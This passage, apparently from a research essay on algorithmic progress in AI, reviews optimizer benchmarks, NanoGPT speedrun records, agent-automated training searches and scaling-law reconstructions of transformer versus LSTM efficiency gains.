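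Mixtures of experts have also become common in large models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that combines a mixture of experts with RMSNorm and Attention Residuals. Kimi K3, a 93-layer model analyzed in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), also uses Attention Residuals. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses the constrained form of Hyper-Connections. So two of the six modifications that did significantly worse in the 2026 tests are, in some form, part of large models released the same year.

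Adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, since a laboratory may choose a component for stability or convenience, or because a competitor uses it. But it does show that a component can fail a re-test and still be useful. The two large re-tests are good reason to distrust a published gain until another team reproduces it. They are much less reliable for estimating how many refinements work, because they miss small gains and sometimes test a different method from the one in the paper. A low success rate also does not mean that refinements contributed little, since a few that work can produce a large gain if each saves enough compute.

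## Optimizer benchmarks and training-speed contests

The two large re-tests of the transformer changed its layers but mostly left the optimizer unchanged. By 2021 researchers had proposed more than a hundred optimizers, and for most of them only the inventors had published tests. Independent benchmarks compare optimizers under common rules. Speed contests let people change almost anything about training to reach a fixed result sooner, so their lists of records show how small gains add up.

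### How SGD, Adam and Muon update the weights

After each batch, the training software calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. SGD multiplies the gradient g by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from the weights w:

w ← w − ηg

In gradient descent, if one weight's gradient is 1 and another's is 0.001, the first weight moves 1,000 times as far. Most versions replace the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients, called momentum, to smooth out noise between batches.

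Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε is normally tiny and prevents division by zero. If two weights have steady gradients of 1 and 0.001, m/√v is about 1 for both, so they move at the same speed. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

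Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages the gradients into a momentum matrix M, which can be factored as M = USVᵀ. U and V describe a set of directions, and S is how strongly M acts along each one. Muon replaces M with roughly UVᵀ, which gives every direction about the same strength. Strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all end up between about 0.7 and 1.1. Computing the factorization exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with five rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW normally still updates the input word vectors and the output layer.

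Comparisons between these rules depend heavily on tuning, partly because some rules contain others as special cases. If ε is much larger than √v, Adam's denominator hardly varies and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. A thorough enough search over Adam's settings therefore can't do worse than SGD, and a study in which SGD wins used too narrow a search. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) treats Adam with a tunable ε as a different optimizer from Adam with a fixed ε.

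### Two benchmarks across many tasks

Schmidt and colleagues tested 15 of the most popular optimizers on eight problems, mostly small image tasks. They tried four tuning budgets, from a single run with default settings to 75 trials, and four learning-rate schedules, for a total of 53,760 training runs. No optimizer won consistently, and the newer ones did not reliably beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them.

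"Descending through a Crowded Valley" (2021) concluded that there were already enough optimizers and urged researchers to look for substantial improvements instead of close variants. It also advised trying several optimizers at their default settings instead of tuning one, but warned that this might not hold for larger problems or transformers. Its largest test problem took about five and a half hours on one older graphics card, and none involved a transformer.

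*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) blamed stalled progress on the lack of a convincing way to compare methods. It proposed AlgoPerf, a competition that measures how long each method takes to reach a target score on fixed hardware. Entrants could change the training algorithm but not the network. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, from 18 entries. In the main category, each entry came with one range of settings for all eight tasks. The organizers drew five settings from that range and recorded the time of the fastest successful run. They did this five times and took the median.

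Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer related to Muon, won. It took about 28% less time on average than a tuned variant of AdamW, a speedup of roughly 1.4x. The savings varied widely by task. On machine translation, the task closest to language modelling, Shampoo saved only 7% and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry reached the target on every task. In a second category, which allowed no outside tuning, the winner beat its baseline by about 8%.

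### Claimed and measured speedups for language models

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. It found that at least five earlier papers had taken the training recipe for their baselines from GPT-3, a much larger model. On a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for many new optimizers.

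Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer one setting at a time on models of up to 520 million weights, stopping when no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. The best weight decay differed between optimizers, at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, which uses only the sign of each update. The team then fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text, and used it to calculate the other optimizers' speedups as compute-equivalent gains, measured in tokens instead of FLOP.

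| Optimizer | Speedup claimed over AdamW | Measured, up to 520 million weights | Measured, 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2x | 1.3x to 1.4x | about 1.1x |
| Soap | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.4x | about 1.1x |
| MARS | 2x | under 1.2x on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2x | under 1.2x on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2x | no significant gain | not tested |

Soap, whose inventors had tuned AdamW separately, came closest to matching its claim. Matrix-based methods such as Muon and Soap consistently did better than those that handle each weight separately. But at 1.2 billion weights, their lead over AdamW was no bigger than that of NAdamW, a minor 2016 modification of Adam. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on ten language tests, averaging 67.0% to AdamW's 67.2%. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind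 AdamW at 7 billion weights.

These speedups measure the reduction in training tokens, not in training time. Matrix-based optimizers do extra computation at each step, though Wen and colleagues say a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%. When the gain in tokens is only 1.1x, an overhead near that limit would cancel almost all of it.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) ranked the optimizers differently in another benchmark from the same month, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights, and at the largest size AdEMAMix and MARS beat Muon. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW with a second, slower running average of gradients. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of about 130,000 tokens or fewer, while Wen and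 colleagues used at least 400,000. Averaging gradients helps more when small batches make them noisy. The two teams also chose different learning rates for their larger models. Both teams tuned far more thoroughly than most papers that introduce an optimizer, and their rankings still differed, so a ranking from a single training setup deserves little trust.

Later work disputes the decline with scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, published in December 2025, attributes consistent gains to adjusting the settings properly as models grow. A sequel to the Wen study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion weights. A modified version, MuonH, which fixes the overall size of weight matrices instead of relying on weight decay, gained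 20% to 30%, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion weights, MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers picked the settings for both runs by hand, a practice the first study had criticized.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on small language and vision models, starting both optimizers from identical weights. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons. With equal training time, Muon led on vision but AdamW led on language, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. Muon was also harder to tune. Choosing one setting at random from a fixed pool worsened its result on the benchmark's validation measure by 13.7%, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. These were small models trained on one chip, where the optimizer's share of the work may be far larger than in a big training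 run.

### Large models trained with Muon

Developers of large models adopted Muon while researchers were still arguing about its benefits. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, and repeats the claim that Muon needs about half as many training steps as AdamW.

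Even a 1.1x gain would justify their switch, since it would save about 9% of the compute, or $4.5 million on a $50 million training run, so their choice doesn't confirm the factor of two. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, ran both optimizers on about 25 billion tokens and chose Muon partly for its stability. The size of the gradients fluctuated less from step to step with Muon, with a volatility of 0.077 compared with 0.191.

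### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon first became known through Jordan's NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a language model as fast as possible to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed sample of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting model has 124 million weights, like the smallest GPT-2. Entrants may change the architecture, optimizer and code, but not the stream of training text. They must also run their program enough times to show, at the 1% significance level, that its average loss meets the target. Jordan prefers this to the usual literature on optimizers. "I only trust speedruns," he says, as quoted by varunneal, a blogger who writes about the contest.

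The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. On October 28, 2026, Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported a time of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster. Counting the first entry, that was the 93rd record. The average improvement over the 92 steps is

(2,700 s / 6.7 s)^(1/92) ≈ 1.067

or 6.7% more speed per record. A few steps were far bigger than that:

| Record | Main change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
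|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Hints from a table of word sequences | 39.9 s | 6.7 s | 5.95x |
| 92 | Bundle of at least six changes | 67.6 s | 39.9 s | 1.69x |
| 5 | ReLU², QK-norm and other known design changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47x |
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encodings | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43x |
| 12 | FlexAttention, a new code library | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43x |
| 9 | Extra skip connections and smaller changes | 10.8 min | 8.2 min | 1.32x |
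| 3 | Muon | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26x |

The typical step was much smaller, with the median record since January 2025 cutting training time by 1.1%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates the savings from 16 changes made in 2025, none of which saved more than 4 seconds. Ten changes to the model and its training saved about 19 seconds in total, and six improvements to the code saved about 9.

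Up to record 91, the contest looks like a clear case of accumulation. The time had fallen 40-fold, at an average of 1.042x per record, and no change since the start of 2025 had saved more than about 8%. The final record then produced a larger speedup than the previous 75 combined. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 30% of all the progress since 2024. Someone extrapolating from the first 91 records would have expected about 45 more before the time fell below 11 seconds.

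Brunborg got this jump by using CPUs that would otherwise sit idle. While the graphics chips train the model, the CPUs build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, listing which tokens most often followed each short sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages from well-known books and other sources, which appear only one to five times in that text, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, but most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases. Counting word sequences is much older than the transformer, so the new part was mainly how Brunborg combined it with a neural network. The result is also a different kind of system, because the model can look things up in far more text than it has time to train on.

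### Where the speedrun's ideas came from

The first 77 records cut training time 31-fold by March 2026. A METR researcher used an AI model to help classify them by origin. The table gives the combined speedup from each origin, and the three figures multiply to roughly 31.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7x |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x |
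| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6x |

The researcher also rated how original each idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adopting a new library, account for a factor of about 21 in the 31x speedup, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones, including Muon. These ratings involve judgment, and the starting point favors borrowed ideas because the 45-minute program lacked several improvements that were already standard elsewhere. Much of the early progress was therefore catching up. A third of the records since January 2025 came from ideas invented for the contest, but by then each one saved much less time.

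A large gain can also depend on hard work that the entrant didn't do. FlexAttention is a sophisticated library that cut training time by 30%, but it counts as a shallow contribution because the entrant only had to adopt it.

Most of the speedup came from training on less text. The 3-minute record was 15 times faster than the first entry and used 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, a 14-fold reduction. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* used AI tools to estimate how much arithmetic successive records required, and found that it fell about as fast as the training time. Faster software therefore seems to have played a smaller part, at least before the latest records.

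### An AI agent's search for small gains

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy automated this kind of search for nanochat, a compact program he maintains for training small language models. nanochat's *Leaderboard* measures how long eight H100 chips need to beat the largest GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. An AI agent could edit the training program, run it for up to five minutes and keep the edit if the result improved. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept 20 changes.

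Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. The time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to adlrocha, in *Auto-research*. That is a cut of 11%, or a speedup of 1.12x. Spread evenly, each change contributed

(2.02 / 1.80)^(1/20) ≈ 1.006

or about 0.6%. One change added regularization to a set of word vectors that had gone without it. In a smaller run, which Garry's List describes, the agent kept 15 of 83 experiments, among them a smaller batch, a longer final phase with a falling learning rate, and shorter attention windows.

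Because the agent kept whatever scored better, some of the 20 changes may have scored better only because of noise. Testing all 20 together on a larger model guards against this for the combined gain, but not for any single change. About 97% of the agent's attempts failed, which shows how many failures a modest gain can involve. The speedrun's public history contains only successes.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, has run agents on a separate track of the speedrun that fixes the model and data and counts training steps. In about 10,000 runs during its first trials, the company found that agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human records to keep improving. The company's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a later round with 18 AI models, in which the best agent closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record.

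### Small models, fixed targets and the order of steps

Jordan concedes that some of the speedrun's techniques probably won't scale, and has tested this once. In October 2024 the speedrun's program was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the first entry. When Jordan enlarged it to 1.5 billion weights, it matched GPT-2 on a commonsense test for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The program thus kept a good part of its advantage at 12 times the size, but nobody has repeated the test for the dozens of later records. Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from the contest would scale or be used in real training runs.

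Aiming at one number for two years also rewards tricks that improve only that number. Record 91 saved a quarter of a second by ruling out impossible next tokens when the program measures the loss. Other gains were more general. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy saying that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun, even though nanochat uses a larger model and scores it on tests instead of loss. By January 2026, those improvements and cheaper computing had cut the cost of matching GPT-2 from about $43,000 to $73.

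As with the steps from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, the size of each gain also depends on what came before it. Record 8 cut the time by 10% by giving the model separate word vectors for input and output. Record 51 went back to shared vectors and, with some retuning, saved 2.5%. Record 53 saved another 2.4% with a bundle of changes that included sharing the vectors for the first two thirds of training and then separating them. Record 73 saved 0.7% by adding a form of Hyper-Connections, and record 77 saved 0.8% by replacing it with something simpler.

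Many records also combine unrelated changes, so even the number of steps is partly arbitrary. In *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, the developer flukeskywalker has begun rearranging the speedrun's components to build stronger plain baselines and learn more about what each component does.

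## Removing components and measuring gains at several scales

The speedrun recorded gains in the order entrants found them, and only at one small size. Gundlach and colleagues instead removed refinements from a modern transformer to measure how much each contributed. They then trained LSTMs and transformers with increasing amounts of compute to see whether the gains stayed the same. Their results are probably the best experimental support for the landmark account, though they depend on a long extrapolation from very small models.

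### Removing one refinement at a time

The ablations started from a transformer with 3.6 million weights. For each test, the team replaced one component with an older one and retuned the learning rate. It then compared how much compute the two versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That loss equals the uncertainty of a choice among 200 equally likely tokens, so these experiments cover only the earliest part of what a language model learns.

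| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encodings | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |
| AdamW instead of Adam | negligible |

Moving the normalization improved efficiency the most, but by less than a factor of two. The RNMT+ researchers had already considered this detail very important in 2018.

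Gundlach and colleagues then reverted four choices together: SwiGLU, rotary encodings, the type and position of the normalization, and the learning-rate schedule. This gave them a "retro" transformer close to the 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but they measured 1.33 times. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7x, but they measured 7.9x. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, and nearly all of the excess comes from the same four refinements, so the two results are not independent evidence of interaction.

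The size of the interaction also depends on whether the gains are measured from fitted curves or individual training runs. The figures of 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves that the team fitted to models of many sizes. Individual runs show gains of 2.7x for the four refinements and 5.9x for the whole path from the LSTM. By that measure, the predicted 3.55x is only about 30% too high.

The choice between fitted curves and individual runs matters even more for dividing the credit. On the fitted curves, the switch from the LSTM to the retro transformer was worth about 5.9x and the later refinements 1.33x, while on the individual runs they were worth about 2.2x and 2.7x. At this tiny scale, the experiment can't settle whether the new architecture or the later refinements contributed more. The case for the architecture depends on how its advantage changes as models grow.

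### Loss curves with different slopes

For the scaling experiments, the team trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers at a dozen or more sizes each, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. It trained them all on the same web text, in passages of 128 tokens. The team searched for the best learning rate at several sizes in each family and fitted a rule to set the rate for the sizes in between. It then fitted a scaling law to the best loss each family reached at each level of compute.

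| Model family | Fitted exponent | Loss above the floor removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The transformer benefits more from each increase in compute than the LSTM does, so its lead keeps growing. A few lines of algebra show how fast. Suppose an old method's loss follows L = E + A × C^(−a) and a new method's follows L = E + B × C′^(−b), where E is the floor, C and C′ are the two compute budgets, and b is larger than a. The two methods reach the same loss when

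A × C^(−a) = B × C′^(−b)

Solving for the new method's budget gives C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b). The compute-equivalent gain is C divided by C′:

gain = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If a/b were 0.8, to take an invented figure, the gain would grow as C^0.2, so increasing compute 100,000-fold would multiply the gain by 10 without any change to the method's code.

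In the formula, C is the old method's budget. Gundlach and colleagues report their historical gains at the new model's budget, C′, where the gain grows faster, as C′^(b/a − 1). In the invented example, a 100,000-fold increase in that budget multiplies the gain by about 18. With the measured exponents for the LSTM and the retro transformer, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.1. An advantage of 5.9x at roughly 10^15 FLOP would grow to about 1,200x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they use for a leading model of 2023.

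The refinements made after 2017 raised the slope only from 0.089 to 0.093. Replacing AdamW with SGD also made little difference to the slope, although it made training less stable. Most earlier studies had likewise found that changes in method do not affect the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison of LSTMs with recurrent highway networks and a 2022 study of translation systems, some of which combined LSTM and transformer parts. But both measured how loss falls with more data, not with more compute. A 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol is closer to the present question, and it found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs.

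### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other gain that grew with scale came from a rule about how to spend a budget. A developer can spend the same compute on a bigger model or on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into the model. By their rule, ten times the compute should buy a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 fitted the loss to both quantities:

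L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, ten times the compute should buy a model about 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the two rules recommend very different models:

| Rule | Weights | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
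| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

A developer using the Chinchilla rule could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. This gain also depends on scale. The formula gives almost no gain at about 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules produce the same results, and a gain of about 60x at GPT-4's training compute.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated these gains without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula is exactly right and that, without it, developers would have followed Kaplan's rule precisely. The second assumption becomes less believable as compute grows. At GPT-4's compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model with about 11 trillion weights, trained on less than a thirtieth as many tokens as it has weights. Someone would surely have tried a different balance of weights and tokens before building it.

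### Progress up to 2023, piece by piece

Gundlach and colleagues combined the fitted curves, the Chinchilla formula and estimates from other papers to reconstruct the efficiency gain for a model trained at the 2023 budget.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer built by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
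| Later refinements, including mixtures of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| All changes | about 3,360x | 100% |

The 2.6x is the 1.33x measured for the four refinements multiplied by about 2x for mixtures of experts, a figure the team took from other papers. So the refinements the team tested itself account for only 3 or 4% of the total, while the two changes that grow with scale account for 88%. An earlier statistical estimate from published models put the total at 22,000x, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in the exponents and many small untested improvements could all contribute to this gap.

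These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision. Many pages, including Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, still give an older total of 6,930x. The revision halved that total, so the new one should be read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The split between the first two rows also depends on the order of the steps. The team gave the LSTM a good balance of model size and training text, but gave the first transformer Kaplan's worse balance. The Chinchilla step therefore corrects a problem the LSTM never had. If both architectures had used good balances, the whole 1,300x (352 × 3.7) would have been credited to the change of architecture.

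Taken at face value, the reconstruction credits most of the progress to one landmark, the transformer, but about three quarters of the transformer's gain, on a log scale, arrived only as companies spent more on training. At the small budgets in the experiments, its advantage on the fitted curves was about 5.9x, not 352x or 1,300x. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, all the progress of the period might amount to only about 20x, less than the 32x that a decade of Moore's law brought to hardware. The transformer and the growth in compute reinforced each other, and neither alone would have produced most of the gain.

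### Fast progress or none, depending on the baseline

Gains that grow with scale also make it harder to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year and changes nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how its progress would look against two baselines.

Measured against LSTMs, the company's models become about 63% more efficient every year, because a transformer's advantage over an LSTM of equal performance grows with scale. With the fitted exponents, a budget that grows about 3.5-fold a year produces this rate. Measured against ordinary dense transformers, which use all their weights for every token, the same models have a constant 2x advantage, so they show no yearly progress.

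Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much worse off a company would be today if nobody had invented the transformer. The comparison with current transformers shows whether anyone has found something new recently. A forecaster who treats a growth rate from the first comparison as the rate of new discoveries will expect a steady stream of inventions when there has not been one.

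Many statistical estimates can't distinguish between these situations. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main method that better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every level of compute. It acknowledges in an appendix that if better algorithms instead change how quickly capability rises with compute, the gain depends on the amount of compute at which it is measured.

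### Five orders of magnitude beyond the data

None of the LSTMs in these experiments used more than about 10^17 FLOP, but the reconstruction applies their curve at budgets more than 100,000 times larger. In the essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes this as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The slope might change over that range. Ho understands from the paper's first author that the project was short of compute, and the final runs took three days on eight older graphics cards.

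Small errors in a slope become large errors in the total when the curves are extrapolated this far. The team tested what would happen if the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's were 25% wider or narrower. When the altered curves still had to pass through the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When the team changed only the exponent, the range was 17x to 2,160,000x, but those curves no longer fit the measurements. The two changes that depend on scale accounted for most of the gain in every test, so the ranking in the table is much more reliable than the total.

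The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the small share given to refinements. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from refinements as constant because the two slopes, 0.089 and 0.093, look the same on a chart. Taken literally, though, the difference makes the gain grow by about 1.1x with every tenfold increase in compute. At 2023 compute budgets it would have doubled, from 1.33x to roughly 2.7x. That would still be far below the transformer's contribution, and the difference between the slopes is too small to extrapolate with confidence.

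A bigger gap is that the team tested only a handful of well-known refinements and stopped at 2023. Four refinements worth 1.33x between them are a poor sample of what people have found since 2017, and the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that a longer list adds up to much more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and credits better algorithms. Training time is a different measure from FLOP, and people spent years working on that one target, but the target is small and fixed, so growing budgets can't explain the gain.

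The team also ran no experiments on training data. It cites estimates that newer datasets improved efficiency about 3x and better tokenization about 1.6x, but leaves both out of its main total. Ho notes that models improved a good deal in the year before the essay, although the compute used to train them grew little. Gains from scale can't explain that, and Ho thinks better data is the likelier cause.

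### Was the LSTM a fair opponent?

The transformer's huge share depends on the LSTM's shallow slope, so it matters whether the comparison was fair. Gundlach and colleagues used a one-layer LSTM at every size, while their transformers had more layers at larger sizes, up to about 16. The LSTM grew only in width, and most of the added weights were in its token vectors. With 50,257 tokens and 384 numbers per vector, these vectors account for about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million weights, leaving little more than 1 million for the recurrent layer.

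The team used one layer because two did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. But simply stacking layers is a weak test of depth. RNMT+, the recurrent translation system that tied with the transformer, combined many layers with layer normalization and other newer techniques. The team concedes that a wider search might find an LSTM that scales better. It found very little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, whereas many groups had spent years working out how to scale transformers.

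The set-up may also have hurt the LSTM in one way and helped it in another. The LSTM's error signal reached back only 32 tokens, a quarter of each passage, which may have limited what it learned. But the short passages, at 128 tokens, hid the LSTM's known difficulty in retaining information from far back in a text. Longer passages might have widened the transformer's lead.

Newer recurrent networks allow a check at realistic sizes. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose main calculations can run in parallel during training. The study trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion weights, using between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute range includes the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation.

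At every level of compute, the best xLSTM, a recurrent model, had a lower loss than the best dense transformer. The slopes were nearly equal, with exponents of 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer when both trained on 22 tokens per weight. Beck and colleagues fitted these exponents without a floor, so they are not comparable with 0.067 and 0.093, but they show no sign of a recurrent network falling far behind as it grows.

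Beck and colleagues developed xLSTM, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the original LSTM. They trained both architectures with a recipe derived from xLSTM's own. Most runs used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention takes a lot of compute, although xLSTM still led in the runs with 2,048. An independent team with a recipe tuned for transformers might find a smaller advantage or none. Even a tie would mean a network can scale well without attention.

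A group at Apple stayed closer to the old design. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, found a way to run an LSTM's token-by-token calculation in parallel:

1. Write the calculations for all the tokens as one large system of equations.
2. Guess every intermediate result at once.
3. Replace the equations with straight-line approximations around the guess, which a computer can solve for all the tokens in parallel.
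4. Use the solution as a better guess and repeat.

Three rounds were enough for the networks the researchers trained, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step version. To make the method practical, they simplified the connections inside the LSTM and a related network, the GRU. With 7 billion weights, the adapted networks reached perplexity comparable to that of similarly sized transformers.

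"Comparable" could cover a several-fold difference in compute, but hardly a several-hundred-fold one. So the large handicap in the 2023 reconstruction is probably specific to the plain one-layer LSTM of 2012, not common to all recurrent models. These results weaken the claim that only attention could have produced the gain, but they don't show that LSTMs would have kept up if the transformer had never been invented. Both recurrent designs came years later and drew on what people had learned from training large transformers.

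They also suggest that the transformer's advance in 2017 was largely that it was easy to train in parallel, if recurrent networks scale about as well once someone makes them parallel. FLOP counts leave out that benefit, as they did in the comparison with RNMT+.

### Which smaller changes depend on scale?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had earlier proposed sorting improvements by whether they need large compute budgets to produce gains. They classed the transformer, mixtures of experts and two more efficient forms of attention as compute-dependent, and layer normalization, rotary encodings and FlashAttention as compute-independent.

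Their gains for the first group come from other people's papers. They credit the transformer with a 20x to 50x gain, based on the training compute its inventors reported in 2017. Both figures come from comparisons with ensembles, but the best competing single model in German translation used only about six times the transformer's compute. A comparison at one scale also can't show whether a gain depends on scale.

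The team also ran its own tests on models with about 50 million and 110 million weights. In multi-query attention, several attention heads share keys and values. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

| Change | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |
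| Layer normalization | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encodings | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalization, rotary encodings and FlashAttention together | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sanderson and colleagues take this as support for their classification, because the two more efficient forms of attention hurt the small model's performance but barely hurt the larger one's. But the combined gain from the supposedly independent improvements also changed with scale, falling by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, the gain would soon disappear, yet large models still use all three improvements.

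The results for sparse attention are also inconsistent. In the larger model, it finished with a loss of 3.42, lower than the baseline's 3.54. By the team's definition, that should be a gain above 1, but the table lists 0.96. With only two model sizes and this inconsistency, the tests can't establish which refinements depend on scale.

A member of the team drew much stronger conclusions from them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) suggested that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain, and that researchers without large budgets would struggle to find the next one. Josephson also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, that people can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small"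 experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which is enough to reveal what works at scale.

The transformer supports Davidson here. On the fitted curves, it already had an advantage of about 6x over the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, a budget so small that almost anyone could have noticed it. Some later methods may show smaller gains at small budgets. Forethought's notes argue that methods that benefit from scale become easier to find as budgets grow, since even a clumsy version beats a well-tuned baseline. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers may have found such methods because compute was growing. If so, the growth in compute deserves some of the credit for their discovery.

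Mixtures of experts may be the most important case that the experiments missed. Gundlach and colleagues count them as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7x at 10^22 FLOP, and the other 20x at only 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ too widely for either to be reliable as an exact figure. If 7x replaced 2x, the 2023 total would rise to about 12,000x, and scale-dependent changes would account for 97% of it on a log scale.

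That would not give sudden breakthroughs a larger part in the history. The idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991, as Sanderson and colleagues note, but it became useful in large language models only after people had worked out how to divide the tokens among the experts and spread the experts over many chips. A gain that grows with scale can come from a new architecture, a better rule for allocating compute, or long engineering work on an old idea.

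### Measuring progress from one year to the next

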